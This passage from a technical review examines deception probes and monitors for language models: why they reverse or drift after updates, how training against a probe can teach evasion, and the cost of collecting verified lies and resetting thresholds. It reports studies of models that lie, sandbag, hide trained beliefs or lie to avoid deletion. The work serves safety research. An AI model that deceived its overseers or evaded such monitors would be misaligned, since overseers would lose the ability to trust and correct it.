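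A truth probe may be more likely to reverse at a late layer. In the models whose ally-only probe reversed, the same kind of probe tracked the truth correctly at some earlier layers. In one Gemma run, its AUROC had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that, even without a model update, the direction that separates true from false statements starts to rotate in the middle layers when researchers instruct a model to lie.

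Jayabahu's experiment shows only that a score below chance is weak evidence that a model has lost or hidden the truth. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which used different tasks and labels.

### Explanations for the reversal that failed

Jayabahu also tried to predict when the ally-only probe would reverse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 on the model rewarded for lying and at least 0.985 on the one instructed to lie, so rewarding lies seemed to hide the truth in a way that instruction did not. But the instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials and gave allies the wrong answer about 10% of the time. In eight pairs from other model families, where both models played the game perfectly, the AUROC was 0.000 on both.

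The rate of lying did not predict the reversal across models either. One Mistral-7B model that was instructed to lie lied on every rival trial, and its probe still reached 0.970, although it also told allies the truth only 53% of the time. The model's confidence in its answers was no better a predictor.

In three training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC at the final layer stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on more than 90% of rival trials, and then collapsed. An operator who checked the probe at earlier checkpoints would have had no warning of the collapse.

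### The same ambiguity in deception probes

Deception probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions have a related weakness. Their labels record which instruction the model received, and the operator hopes that this matches whether the model lied. Suppose that the model writes its own answers, with equal numbers under each instruction, and lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one. The share of examples on which the two labels agree is

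γ = ½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d].

Jayabahu found that Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to lie, so its average rate of obedience, γ, is 0.785. A Gemma model had a γ of 1 because it obeyed both instructions perfectly. No one can tell from that model's training examples whether the probe detects lies or only the instruction to lie. If an update makes a model more obedient, the same procedure can produce a more ambiguous training set.

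Researchers usually train deception probes on responses they supply, rather than ones the model writes. Jayabahu tried this in the game with responses that stated no bit and so could not be lies. Probes still separated the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000 on an easy split of the data and 0.66 to 0.95 on unfamiliar trials and wordings. A high score on this kind of training data therefore does not by itself show that a probe detects lying.

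### Differences created by refitting

Refitting a probe can make a model appear to have changed when it hasn't. Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and gave it 15 differently worded instructions to lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained a truth probe on the ally trials from one wording and froze it, then scored each of the other 14 wordings with both the frozen probe and a new probe fitted to that wording's own ally trials.

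The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. An operator who retrains a probe on honest examples after an update, and validates it on more honest examples, could replace a working probe with a reversed one without noticing.

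Freezing a probe can be riskier than refitting it. When Jayabahu took a truth probe trained on both kinds of trial and moved it from the stated bit to the inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. It is therefore worth scoring both probes on the same labelled deceptive cases before discarding either.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes during fine-tuning

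*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) follows probes through fine-tuning step by step. The training signal came from a probe for harmful responses. This is a harsher test than an ordinary update because training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe while the unwanted behaviour continues.

The experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. The researchers fitted the harmfulness probe to 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, then either froze it for 50 training steps or refitted it after each step in one of two ways. A continuously updated probe resumed fitting from its current weights, using the same labelled texts and the model's new activations. A retrained probe started from scratch each time.

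The frozen linear probe's scores for harmful and benign completions both fell during training. The average harmful score dropped below the fixed threshold, and the probe stopped flagging harmful text. The classes were still separable, since a newly fitted linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The researchers tested new probes rather than a lower threshold, but recalibration can correct a shift that both classes share.

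The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction, and new probes fitted after those runs did about as well as probes had before training. The two refitting methods gave similar results, so refitting to current activations seems to matter more than whether the probe starts from its old weights.

The paper includes one test with deception probes, on Qwen3-14B. After training with continuously updated probes, new linear probes separated instructed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as on the original model. On MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72. The AUROC was already 0.73 before training, so the fine-tuning did not cause most of this weakness. Although the probes had been fitted only to instructed lies, they did generalize to the "convincing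 game" part of Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors, where AUROC was 1.00 before training and 0.99 to 1.00 after it.

### Why a 90° rotation can be harmless

Two probes can be at right angles and still measure nearly the same thing. Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98, because both depend almost entirely on the first feature.

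Ying and colleagues use a measure that allows for this. For probe directions w_A and w_B, and a covariance matrix Σ computed from the test activations, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

Across pairs of truth and lying datasets, the correlation between two probes' scores on the same responses explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other. The ordinary cosine similarity between the probes explained 56%. An operator can compute the correlation without labels, but a high value shows only that the old and new probes agree, and both could be wrong.

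Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) give a real example with truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained Llama 3.3 70B to adopt the outlook of historical characters and measured how much more its truth score rose for false claims the character would have believed than for comparable claims the character would have rejected. The probe direction rotated by about 66° on average (cosine 0.40). On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the difference was 0.04 with the frozen probe and 0.20 with a retrained probe. It was 0.39 when the researchers kept the old direction but reset the scale using true and false statements on the new model. The old direction still worked, and most of the frozen probe's apparent failure was in its calibration.

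### Telling the explanations apart

A low deception score on a false answer can mean that the representation of deception has moved, that the model now believes the answer, or that the probe never measured deception. If the model believes what it says, the answer is a mistake rather than strategic deception, and a low score may be correct. Different observations point to each explanation:

| Explanation | Old probe on the old model, in cases where deception and its usual cues come apart | New probe on the new model | Behaviour of the new model |
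|---|---|---|---|
| The representation moved | Works | Separates lies from honest answers | Gives the true answer when it has no reason to lie |
| The belief changed | Works | A truth probe scores the false claim as true | Defends the false claim and reasons from it |
| The probe never measured deception | Fails | Has the same fault if its training examples contain the same cues | No particular pattern |

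Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training (here, on bad medical advice) makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the truth scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. In the misaligned model, the truth scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. That model defended 56% of all the false claims tested and reasoned from 82% of them.

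The misaligned model's truth direction had also rotated, so the researchers repeated the measurement with the old probe and its old scale. For claims denying historical atrocities, truth scores rose by 0.48 with the old probe and 0.29 with a new one. Because both probes showed a rise, refitting is unlikely to have created the effect. The behavioural test is weaker evidence on its own. The misaligned model also defended false claims on harmless subjects, where its truth scores hardly moved, so some of what looked like belief was probably a general tendency not to back down.

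To test whether a probe ever measured deception, an operator needs examples in which lies lack the usual cues of lying and honest statements have them. Ying and colleagues asked a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect false statements, and counted true statements as lies because they broke that expectation. On this test, a truth probe that responded only to factual truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that responded only to whether the statement met expectations should have an AUROC near 1. Their probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance, which suggests that the scores mixed the two.

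Training data made by fine-tuning one honest and one dishonest copy of a model needs a different control, which is a second probe trained to tell apart two copies fine-tuned on material unrelated to honesty. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that probes separated the honest and dishonest copies almost perfectly, but the control probe did just as well, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The dishonesty probe could therefore have been detecting traces of fine-tuning. Operators can run both kinds of control on the current model before an update arrives. A probe that fails them needs different training examples whether or not the model changes.

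## Obtaining honest and dishonest examples from the new version

Retraining a probe, or just testing the old one, requires responses reliably labeled as honest or dishonest. An operator may have saved many from the old model, but each label records whether that model was lying, and the new model may believe different things. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where lies and honest answers differ only in what the model knows. When asked whether it knew the answers to hazardous questions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied exactly "I do not know the answer." 190 times. In 78 cases this was a lie, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew, and in 112 it was honest. If an update teaches the model some of the missing answers, the same reply to those questions becomes a lie, and the stored "honest" label is wrong for the new model.

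### What the operator can keep

The operator can reuse the questions, prompts and correct answers after an update, but has to collect the responses and the evidence of belief from the new model. If the operator runs old transcripts through the new model instead, the activations show how it processes a lie that it might never have generated.

A prompt that made the old model lie may also have a different effect on the new one. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of a test that tells the model to answer a biosecurity question with a single letter and warns that the right letter will help the user make a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A scorer that read only the letter would count this as a lie, even though the model had admitted what it was doing. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend checking by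 hand any deception test designed for another model.

Even neighbouring versions of a model can respond differently to the same training. Cooney and colleagues used one recipe to train seven kinds of hidden behaviour into Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They had to drop one behaviour for Qwen 3.5 because the model did not lie about it often enough to build a dataset, but the Qwen 3.6 model lied often enough. In another behaviour, the model secretly believes that it knows the user's gender. On unfamiliar tasks where gender mattered, the Qwen 3.5 models acted on that belief 60% of the time and the Qwen 3.6 models 78%.

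### Four kinds of example

The cheapest examples are the least like the deception that the probe has to catch:

| Kind of example | How to collect it | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Run everyday prompts through the new model | Threshold and feature statistics | Little of it resembles a lie |
| Honest answers in tempting situations | Put the model under pressure and keep answers that match its beliefs | Realistic false-positive rates | The model may evade the question |
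| Instructed lies | Tell the model to lie about things it knows | Retraining | The probe may learn the instruction |
| Spontaneous lies | Apply pressure without asking for a lie, then verify | Testing recall and retraining | Unpredictable yield |

Ordinary chat needs almost no labelling, because the operator can assume that nearly all of it is honest. Setting a threshold requires only these honest answers, but refitting the probe also requires dishonest ones. A threshold set on ordinary chat can still be useless for detecting a particular kind of lie. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instructed pairs and tested it on 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, most of them false denials. The probe ranked the lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but caught none at the threshold that flagged 1% of Alpaca responses.

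After removing the lies from a model's answers under pressure, the operator still has to separate the honest answers from the rest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The MASK Benchmark* that no model they reported on was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the other cases, the model lied, avoided the question or had no consistent belief.

The last two kinds in the table are on-policy if the new model writes the responses itself. Paper Notes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a summary of work by Kirch and colleagues, reports that probes for behaviour visible in the text are robust to changes in their data, but probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging are much more vulnerable to changes in subject matter. The summary recommends testing on responses that the model wrote under an incentive, to predict failures in real monitoring.

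To test whether a model's own lies make better training data, Al Zami and colleagues trained one probe on 550 instructed-pair examples and another on 3,285 of Llama's own responses, including 1,634 lies. The second probe had a higher mean AUROC across five lie datasets, 0.878 against 0.778, but it was trained on six times as much data, which may explain part of the gain. Balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the true-negative rate) hardly changed at the threshold set on Alpaca, from 0.626 to 0.630. The second probe did worse on the identically worded denials, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.779.

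### Checking that a response is a lie

Verification starts by establishing what the model believes. Each MASK example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues ask about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the proposition has only two possible answers. If the replies are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.

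Ren and colleagues then put the same proposition to the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a client. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, S. The reply counts as a lie if S differs from B, the value the model believes. The comparison does not use the true value, so sincere mistakes do not count as lies. On 150 examples that they labelled by hand, the automatic pipeline matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

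The model must also intend its audience to accept the false statement. Ren and colleagues wrote the MASK prompts so that the output could plausibly mislead someone, instead of testing for this intent in each response. They avoided obvious fiction, as well as made-up evidence that might change the model's beliefs.

If a lie is defined as any statement that contradicts what the model believes, the definition can cover responses that few people would call lies. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, points to a response in Liars' Bench. The model first says that Ankara is in Turkey, then announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says the city is in Luxembourg. The benchmark labels this a lie, although the model has told the reader the truth. A sarcastic remark about the weather would also count as a lie under this definition.

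### Three objections to current labels

Smith and colleagues argue that even careful checks leave three doubts, the first of which is whether the behaviour is deliberate or habitual. In their example, a model that summarises loan applications is rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may be trying to fool the monitor or may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To find out, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

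The second problem is that a model may treat the prompt as fiction and role-play, without intending to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones judged most of them implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the prompt. The question itself may have raised the suspicion, so the result doesn't show that the models recognised the fiction while answering the prompts. But if newer models recognise tests more often, a prompt that made the old version lie could lead the updated version to role-play instead.

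Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to argue Gemini out of the claim, but telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK persona. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be mislabelling a sincere statement.

Several research groups have tried to work around these doubts:

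- **Define lying by the assistant's usual beliefs.** Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant says in five neutral samples, even when the model is playing a character. They argue that users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. This avoids the question of intent, but the resulting probe detects falsehood rather than strategic deception.
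- **Read the model's reasoning.** If the model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is fairly secure. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, but a dataset built this way labels every unspoken deception as honest and rewards probes that recognise talk about deceiving.
- **Train in a belief and a lie about it.** Cooney and colleagues did this, and checked that the model also used the belief on unfamiliar tasks. They acknowledge that proving a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so such datasets can contain only lies that some method already detects.

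None of these removes all three doubts, but an operator comparing two versions should at least use the same definition of a lie for both.

### Lies from 12 settings

The Anthropic study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected lies that the tested models wrote themselves. In one setting, a chess-playing model learns that it will be deleted if it plays too well. In another, a model picks an answer because a star marks it, then gives an unrelated justification. The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

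The researchers first recorded the model's neutral answer and then looked for cases where the model contradicted it under pressure. GPT-5 reviewed these candidates with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. For one type of sycophancy, 46% changed, partly because the earlier method had counted random changes of answer as agreement with the user. GPT-5 agreed with a human reviewer on 60–100% of cases, depending on the category, with at most ten cases in each.

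They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, so these detectors are language models rather than probes on activations. Training on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other half reached only about 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 or so examples, and combining more datasets did not help with unfamiliar lies. Transfer depended on how similar the lies were on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

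Hopkins and colleagues had suspected that earlier detectors failed because they learned from text the model did not write. Their result suggests that training on the model's own lies is not enough if those lies cover the wrong kinds of deception.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar gap with probes on activations. The researchers asked Mistral Small 3.1 whether its last response was deceptive and probed the last token of that exchange. On four kinds of lie, a probe trained on other data had an AUROC of 0.42–0.54, while a probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the rest reached 0.75–1.00. The second range is a best case because the training and test examples come from the same source, but it shows that the activations held a usable signal that the first probe had not learned to detect from its general training data.

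### Lies with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues' 13 trained models are a harder test because no prompt tells them to lie. The researchers wrote a description of each hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses with that description in the prompt, and had another model correct those responses. They then removed the description and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses. For example, a model trained to treat the user as female uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. When asked directly, it states in its private reasoning that it knows the user's gender, then denies this in its answer.

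The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief. The reasoning was part of the training data and might not reflect what the model computes, so they also tested some models on new tasks. The models that sandbag in maths reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of new maths questions.

The instructed-pairs probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained liars, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a recall of about 9% at a 1% false-positive rate, and a balanced accuracy of about 0.54. The weaker ranking alone can therefore explain most of the drop in balanced accuracy at a strict threshold.

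Cooney and colleagues had retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model, so neither old weights nor old coordinates caused the failure. When the researchers put the gender secret in the prompt instead of training it into the model, this probe still did badly, which suggests that it does not handle that kind of lie.

A second probe reads the model's answer when someone asks whether it has just lied. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on the trained liars, but it still scored 0.85 when the gender secret was in the prompt, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have caused the drop. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. All 13 models come from two closely related versions of Qwen, and lies that arise in ordinary training may look different.

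### Honest and false answers under the same prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues' dataset shows why honest examples need as much care as lies. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions about 1,486 facts, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician. A language model checked the 8,916 responses, and one of the researchers then reviewed them. They kept a question only if all three models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely as the character.

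In this form, the system prompt reveals the label. Most of the eight earlier probes had AUROCs of 0.86–0.94 on Llama. The researchers then placed both answers under the character's prompt, so probes could no longer use the difference between prompts. The instructed-pairs probe fell from 0.862 to below chance, and the probe that uses a question about whether the model lied fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset that pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, barely changed, at 0.901.

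Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many probes were detecting disobedience, since honest answers usually also follow instructions. They trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instruction called for a wrong answer, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. This probe scored 0.976 when the truthful and false answers were given under the same prompt. However, the model would not normally have given the truthful answers while playing the character, so half of the test is off-policy.

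Operators should collect honest and deceptive answers under the same prompts where possible, and include truthful answers that disobey an instruction. The examples may still contain other false cues. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses a question about lying passed all three of the researchers' tests for such cues almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when the honest and deceptive answers both appeared under the character's prompt.

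### Sizes and yields of existing datasets

Public datasets are large, but none contains the new model's own responses:

| Dataset | Size | What a new version can use |
|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench | 72,863 responses from four models, in seven tests | Prompts and belief checks |
| MASK | 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public | Prompts and belief checks |
| DolusChat | About 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply | Off-policy pairs |
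| UK AI Security Institute's belief-labelled responses | For Llama 3.3 70B, 3,285 in a training split and 2,228 in a validation split | Off-policy examples |

Moustafa and colleagues report that DolusChat's deceptive replies are split roughly equally among fabrication, omission and exaggeration. DolusChat is the only one of the four that supplies ready-made pairs on this scale.

The share of lies in a finished dataset is a rough guide to how often a model lies. In the part of Liars' Bench written by Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues count 3,045 lies among 5,432 responses about instructed deception (56%) and 423 among 1,080 about insider trading (39%). In two tests that rely on the model's reluctance to help with harmful requests, lies make up about 6%. Both tests contain exactly 2,000 honest responses, which suggests that the makers capped honest responses, so the real rate of lying may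 have been lower. Lies make up 50% of the institute's Llama responses in the training split (1,634 lies) and 78% in the validation split (1,730 lies), but those shares may also reflect how the institute chose the examples.

Lie rates under pressure are more informative. Ren and colleagues measured lie rates of 27–63% in models from early 2025. In Hopkins and colleagues' settings, overall rates ranged from 20% for Qwen3-235B to 42% for GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-OSS-20B at 26%. The rates varied widely by setting. Every model lied more than 76% of the time in the sandbagging tests, while rates in the sycophancy tests were below about 32%.

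Instructing a model to be honest or deceptive does not reliably produce usable examples either. Al Zami and colleagues gave four models the same honest and deceptive roles. A judge found that Gemma 3 27B played its role fully in 96% of responses, but Qwen2.5-72B did so in only 28%. Moving the role description from the system prompt to the user's message and adding an instruction to stay in character raised Qwen's share to 69%. If an operator's old prompts stop working after an update, the same change may recover some of the lost examples.

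### The cost of 50, 500 and 3,000 verified lies

These yields allow a rough estimate. If the model lies on a share r of prompts and 75% of apparent lies survive review, collecting L verified lies takes about

L / (0.75 r)

prompts. The 75% comes from the share of labels that Hopkins and colleagues left unchanged, although some of their changes may have turned honest answers into lies. Each prompt also needs about five neutral questions to establish the belief, as in MASK, so the model writes six responses per prompt. The table gives the number of prompts, with the total number of responses in brackets:

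| Source of lies | Assumed lie rate | 50 lies | 500 lies | 3,000 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to lie | 60% | 110 (670) | 1,100 (6,700) | 6,700 (40,000) |
| Pressure without instructions | 30% | 220 (1,300) | 2,200 (13,000) | 13,000 (80,000) |
| Settings where lies are rare | 6% | 1,100 (6,700) | 11,000 (67,000) | 67,000 (400,000) |

Generating short responses on this scale is feasible for most operators, and asking several pressure questions about the same fact would reduce the number of belief checks needed. Human review takes longer. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each apparent lie, obtaining 50 verified lies takes about two hours, 500 takes 22 hours and 3,000 takes 133 hours. Reviewing the honest examples would take more time.

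Long agent transcripts are far more expensive to check. According to *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, checking one coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. Even at $1,000 each, reviewing the 67 candidates needed for 50 verified lies would cost $67,000. Most operators could not realistically afford 500 or 3,000 verified lies of this kind, even though these lies may be closest to what a deception monitor has to catch.

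The supply of varied prompts is also limited. At the lie rates measured on MASK, its 1,000 public examples would give about 200–470 verified lies, enough for the smallest target but not for 500. Sampling each prompt repeatedly would produce more lies, but they would be similar. Hopkins and colleagues' results suggest that extra examples of familiar lies add little. Public prompts may also have entered the new model's training data. Ren and colleagues keep 500 MASK examples private to detect this kind of overfitting.

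The biggest uncertainty is how often the new version lies, which a small pilot can narrow down. If 30 of 100 varied prompts produce lies, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%, and collecting 500 verified lies would take about 1,700 to 3,200 prompts.

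## Resetting the threshold and rescaling the scores

Resetting the threshold takes the least work of any repair after an update and requires no labelled lies. If the probe still ranks deceptive responses above honest ones, the operator can score honest examples on the new model and choose a new threshold from those scores. This restores the false-positive rate, but the operator still needs labelled lies to measure how many the probe catches.

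### Choosing a new threshold

To reset the threshold for a target false-positive rate α, the operator:

1. collects n honest responses from the new model, none of which played a part in training the probe;
2. scores each one with the frozen probe, exactly as the live monitor would;
3. sorts the scores from highest to lowest;
4. sets T to the k-th highest score, where k is αn rounded down.

With 1,000 responses and a target of flagging 1% of them, the threshold T is the tenth-highest score. If tied scores at T would push the flagged share above the target, T moves up to the next higher score. The probe's weights, feature statistics and layer stay the same.

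Shire and Kim tested this on their probes for harmful prompts, using the nine main results from the first phase of their study. With 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the new threshold gave an average false-positive rate of 0.98 to 1.02 times the 1% target. With other harmless prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02.

Recall after the reset ranged from 0.351 to 0.721. It fell below its original level only in the two results for Mistral-7B v0.1 and its instruction-tuned version:

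| Prompt dataset | Recall before the update | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.396 | 0.791 | 0.351 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.713 | 0.894 | 0.626 |

After the update, the old threshold flagged about 10 to 17 times as many harmless prompts, which is the only reason it seemed to catch far more harmful ones. Resetting the threshold removed both those false alarms and the extra recall. In the other seven results, recall stayed close to its original level or rose above it.

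### How many honest examples to score

Shire and Kim averaged their results over 1,000 random splits of their prompts, but an operator resets the threshold once, from one sample. Their averages don't show how large the error from a single reset can be.

Suppose that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the honest responses the monitor will see. The true false-positive rate at the k-th highest score exceeds some value q only if fewer than k of the n examples fall in the top fraction q of that distribution. Each example does so with probability q, so

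P(true rate > q) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1.

When the threshold is set at the kth-highest of n scores from non-deceptive examples, the probe's true false-positive rate follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. For the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, this is Beta(10, 991), which has a mean of almost 1% and 95% of its probability between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A single reset could therefore leave the false-positive rate at about half the intended 1%, or at 1.7 times it.

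For larger samples, Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb from work on security detectors. To keep a false-positive rate p within a relative error r, the operator needs about

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

honest examples. A 1% rate takes 1,600 examples for an error of ±50%, 6,400 for ±25% and 40,000 for ±10%. A 0.1% rate takes ten times as many. The error depends on how many examples score above the threshold, which is why strict thresholds need such large samples. Collecting 6,400 ordinary chat responses is easy, but collecting that many honest answers from situations that tempt the model to lie is not.

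The ordinary reset aims for the target false positive rate on average, so the actual rate exceeds the target about half the time, even with a large sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by choosing thresholds for a 5% limit on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the thresholds met the limit, and cross-validation did not help.

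Their solution is to choose a stricter rank. The operator sets q in the sum above to the limit α and takes the largest k for which the probability of exceeding it is at most δ, such as 5%. The strictest available choice is the highest score in the sample, where k = 1 and the condition becomes

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

For 95% confidence, this requires at least 299 honest examples for a 1% limit and 59 for a 5% limit. The last column of the table uses the earlier worked example, in which a false-positive rate of exactly 1% gives 75% recall:

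| Honest examples | Rank for 1% on average | 95% range of the true rate | Rank for at most 1% with 95% confidence | Average rate at the stricter rank | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1st | 0.03–3.6% | None | – | – |
| 300 | 3rd | 0.2–2.4% | 1st | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10th | 0.5–1.7% | 5th | 0.50% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 50th | 0.7–1.3% | 39th | 0.78% | 72% |

The guarantee lowers recall by 14 percentage points with 300 honest examples but by only three with 5,000, so adding honest examples can improve recall even though they contain no lies.

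These figures assume independent examples. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts carry less information than answers to 1,000 different prompts. The examples must also be new to the probe, because it was trained to give its honest training examples low scores, and a threshold based on them would probably be too low. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests probes for harmful prompts after fine-tuning. One of its experiments set the threshold using prompts the probe had already been trained on, while a stricter version used separate prompts for training, setting the threshold and testing. Both set the threshold from only 100 benign prompts. For a target false positive rate of 5%, that leaves a 95% range of about 1.6% to 9.9% for the actual rate.

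An operator with few honest examples could instead estimate the mean and standard deviation of their scores and place T 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. This method uses every score, not only the highest few. If the scores are normally distributed, 100 examples then give a range of about 0.3% to 2.6%, compared with 0.03% to 3.6% for the ranking method. But in eight of Shire and Kim's nine results, the 99th percentile of the harmless scores after the update was higher than this formula would give, so the formula would have set those thresholds too low.

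### Which honest examples to score

A larger sample does not help if it contains the wrong kind of example. Shire and Kim describe an experiment on this in *The base case*, an anonymous submission made public in October 2026. *The base case* took safety probes trained on checkpoints of two models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and applied them to other checkpoints without retraining. The rankings carried over, but the false-positive rate drifted from the 5% for which the threshold had been set. It drifted less when the earlier checkpoint had already gone through some post-training. Choosing new thresholds to match the old decisions on benign inputs restored the false-positive rate only when those inputs came from the same population as the ones used to validate the original threshold.

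For deception probes, the most likely mismatch is between ordinary chat and honest answers given under pressure. Suppose ordinary honest responses have a mean score of 0, as in the worked example, and honest responses under pressure have a mean of 1 with the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the ordinary responses but 9% of those under pressure. If a tenth of honest responses are given under pressure, the overall false-positive rate is 1.8%. Raising the threshold to 3.33 lowers the false-positive rate for responses under pressure to 1%, but it also lowers recall from 75% to 37%.

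The honest examples used to set the threshold should contain the same mix of situations as live traffic, and the operator should check the false-positive rate in each situation separately. If the monitor can distinguish these situations while running, it can use a different threshold for each.

Shire and Kim could reuse their stored prompts because their probes scored prompts. A deception probe scores responses, so the new model has to answer the stored prompts first. A threshold set on the old model's responses could be misleading, especially if the new model writes longer or shorter answers, because scores averaged over more tokens usually vary less.

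Some of the new answers may be lies, which would raise the threshold. If 1% of the supposedly honest responses are deceptive, the reset in the worked example sets the threshold at 2.67 instead of 2.33. The false-positive rate drops to about 0.4%, and recall drops from 75% to 63%. The highest-scoring responses influence the threshold most, so the operator should check those by hand. Discarding one just because its score is high would bias the threshold downward. The stored examples also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim found that replacing 10 of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts left the new threshold catching at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

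### Thresholds for responses and for tokens

The operator also has to compute scores the same way when setting the threshold and when running the monitor. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in the original deception probe's released code, which set the threshold from pooled token scores even though the monitor averages the scores over each response.

The correction lowered recall, so the corrected threshold must have been higher than the original. The original must therefore have flagged more than the intended 1% of calibration responses, so part of the reported recall came from allowing more false alarms than intended.

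Pooling token scores can set the threshold too low when responses differ in length. Suppose 970 of 1,000 honest responses have 200 tokens each, with token scores centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 30 have only five tokens each, and their average scores are spread evenly between 2.5 and 5. These short responses supply less than 0.1% of all tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled 99th percentile, which is about 2.3. But all 30 averages exceed that threshold, so the monitor flags 3% of honest responses instead of the intended 1%. The correct threshold is the tenth-highest average, about 4.2. Cooney and colleagues do not say whether short responses caused the error in the original code.

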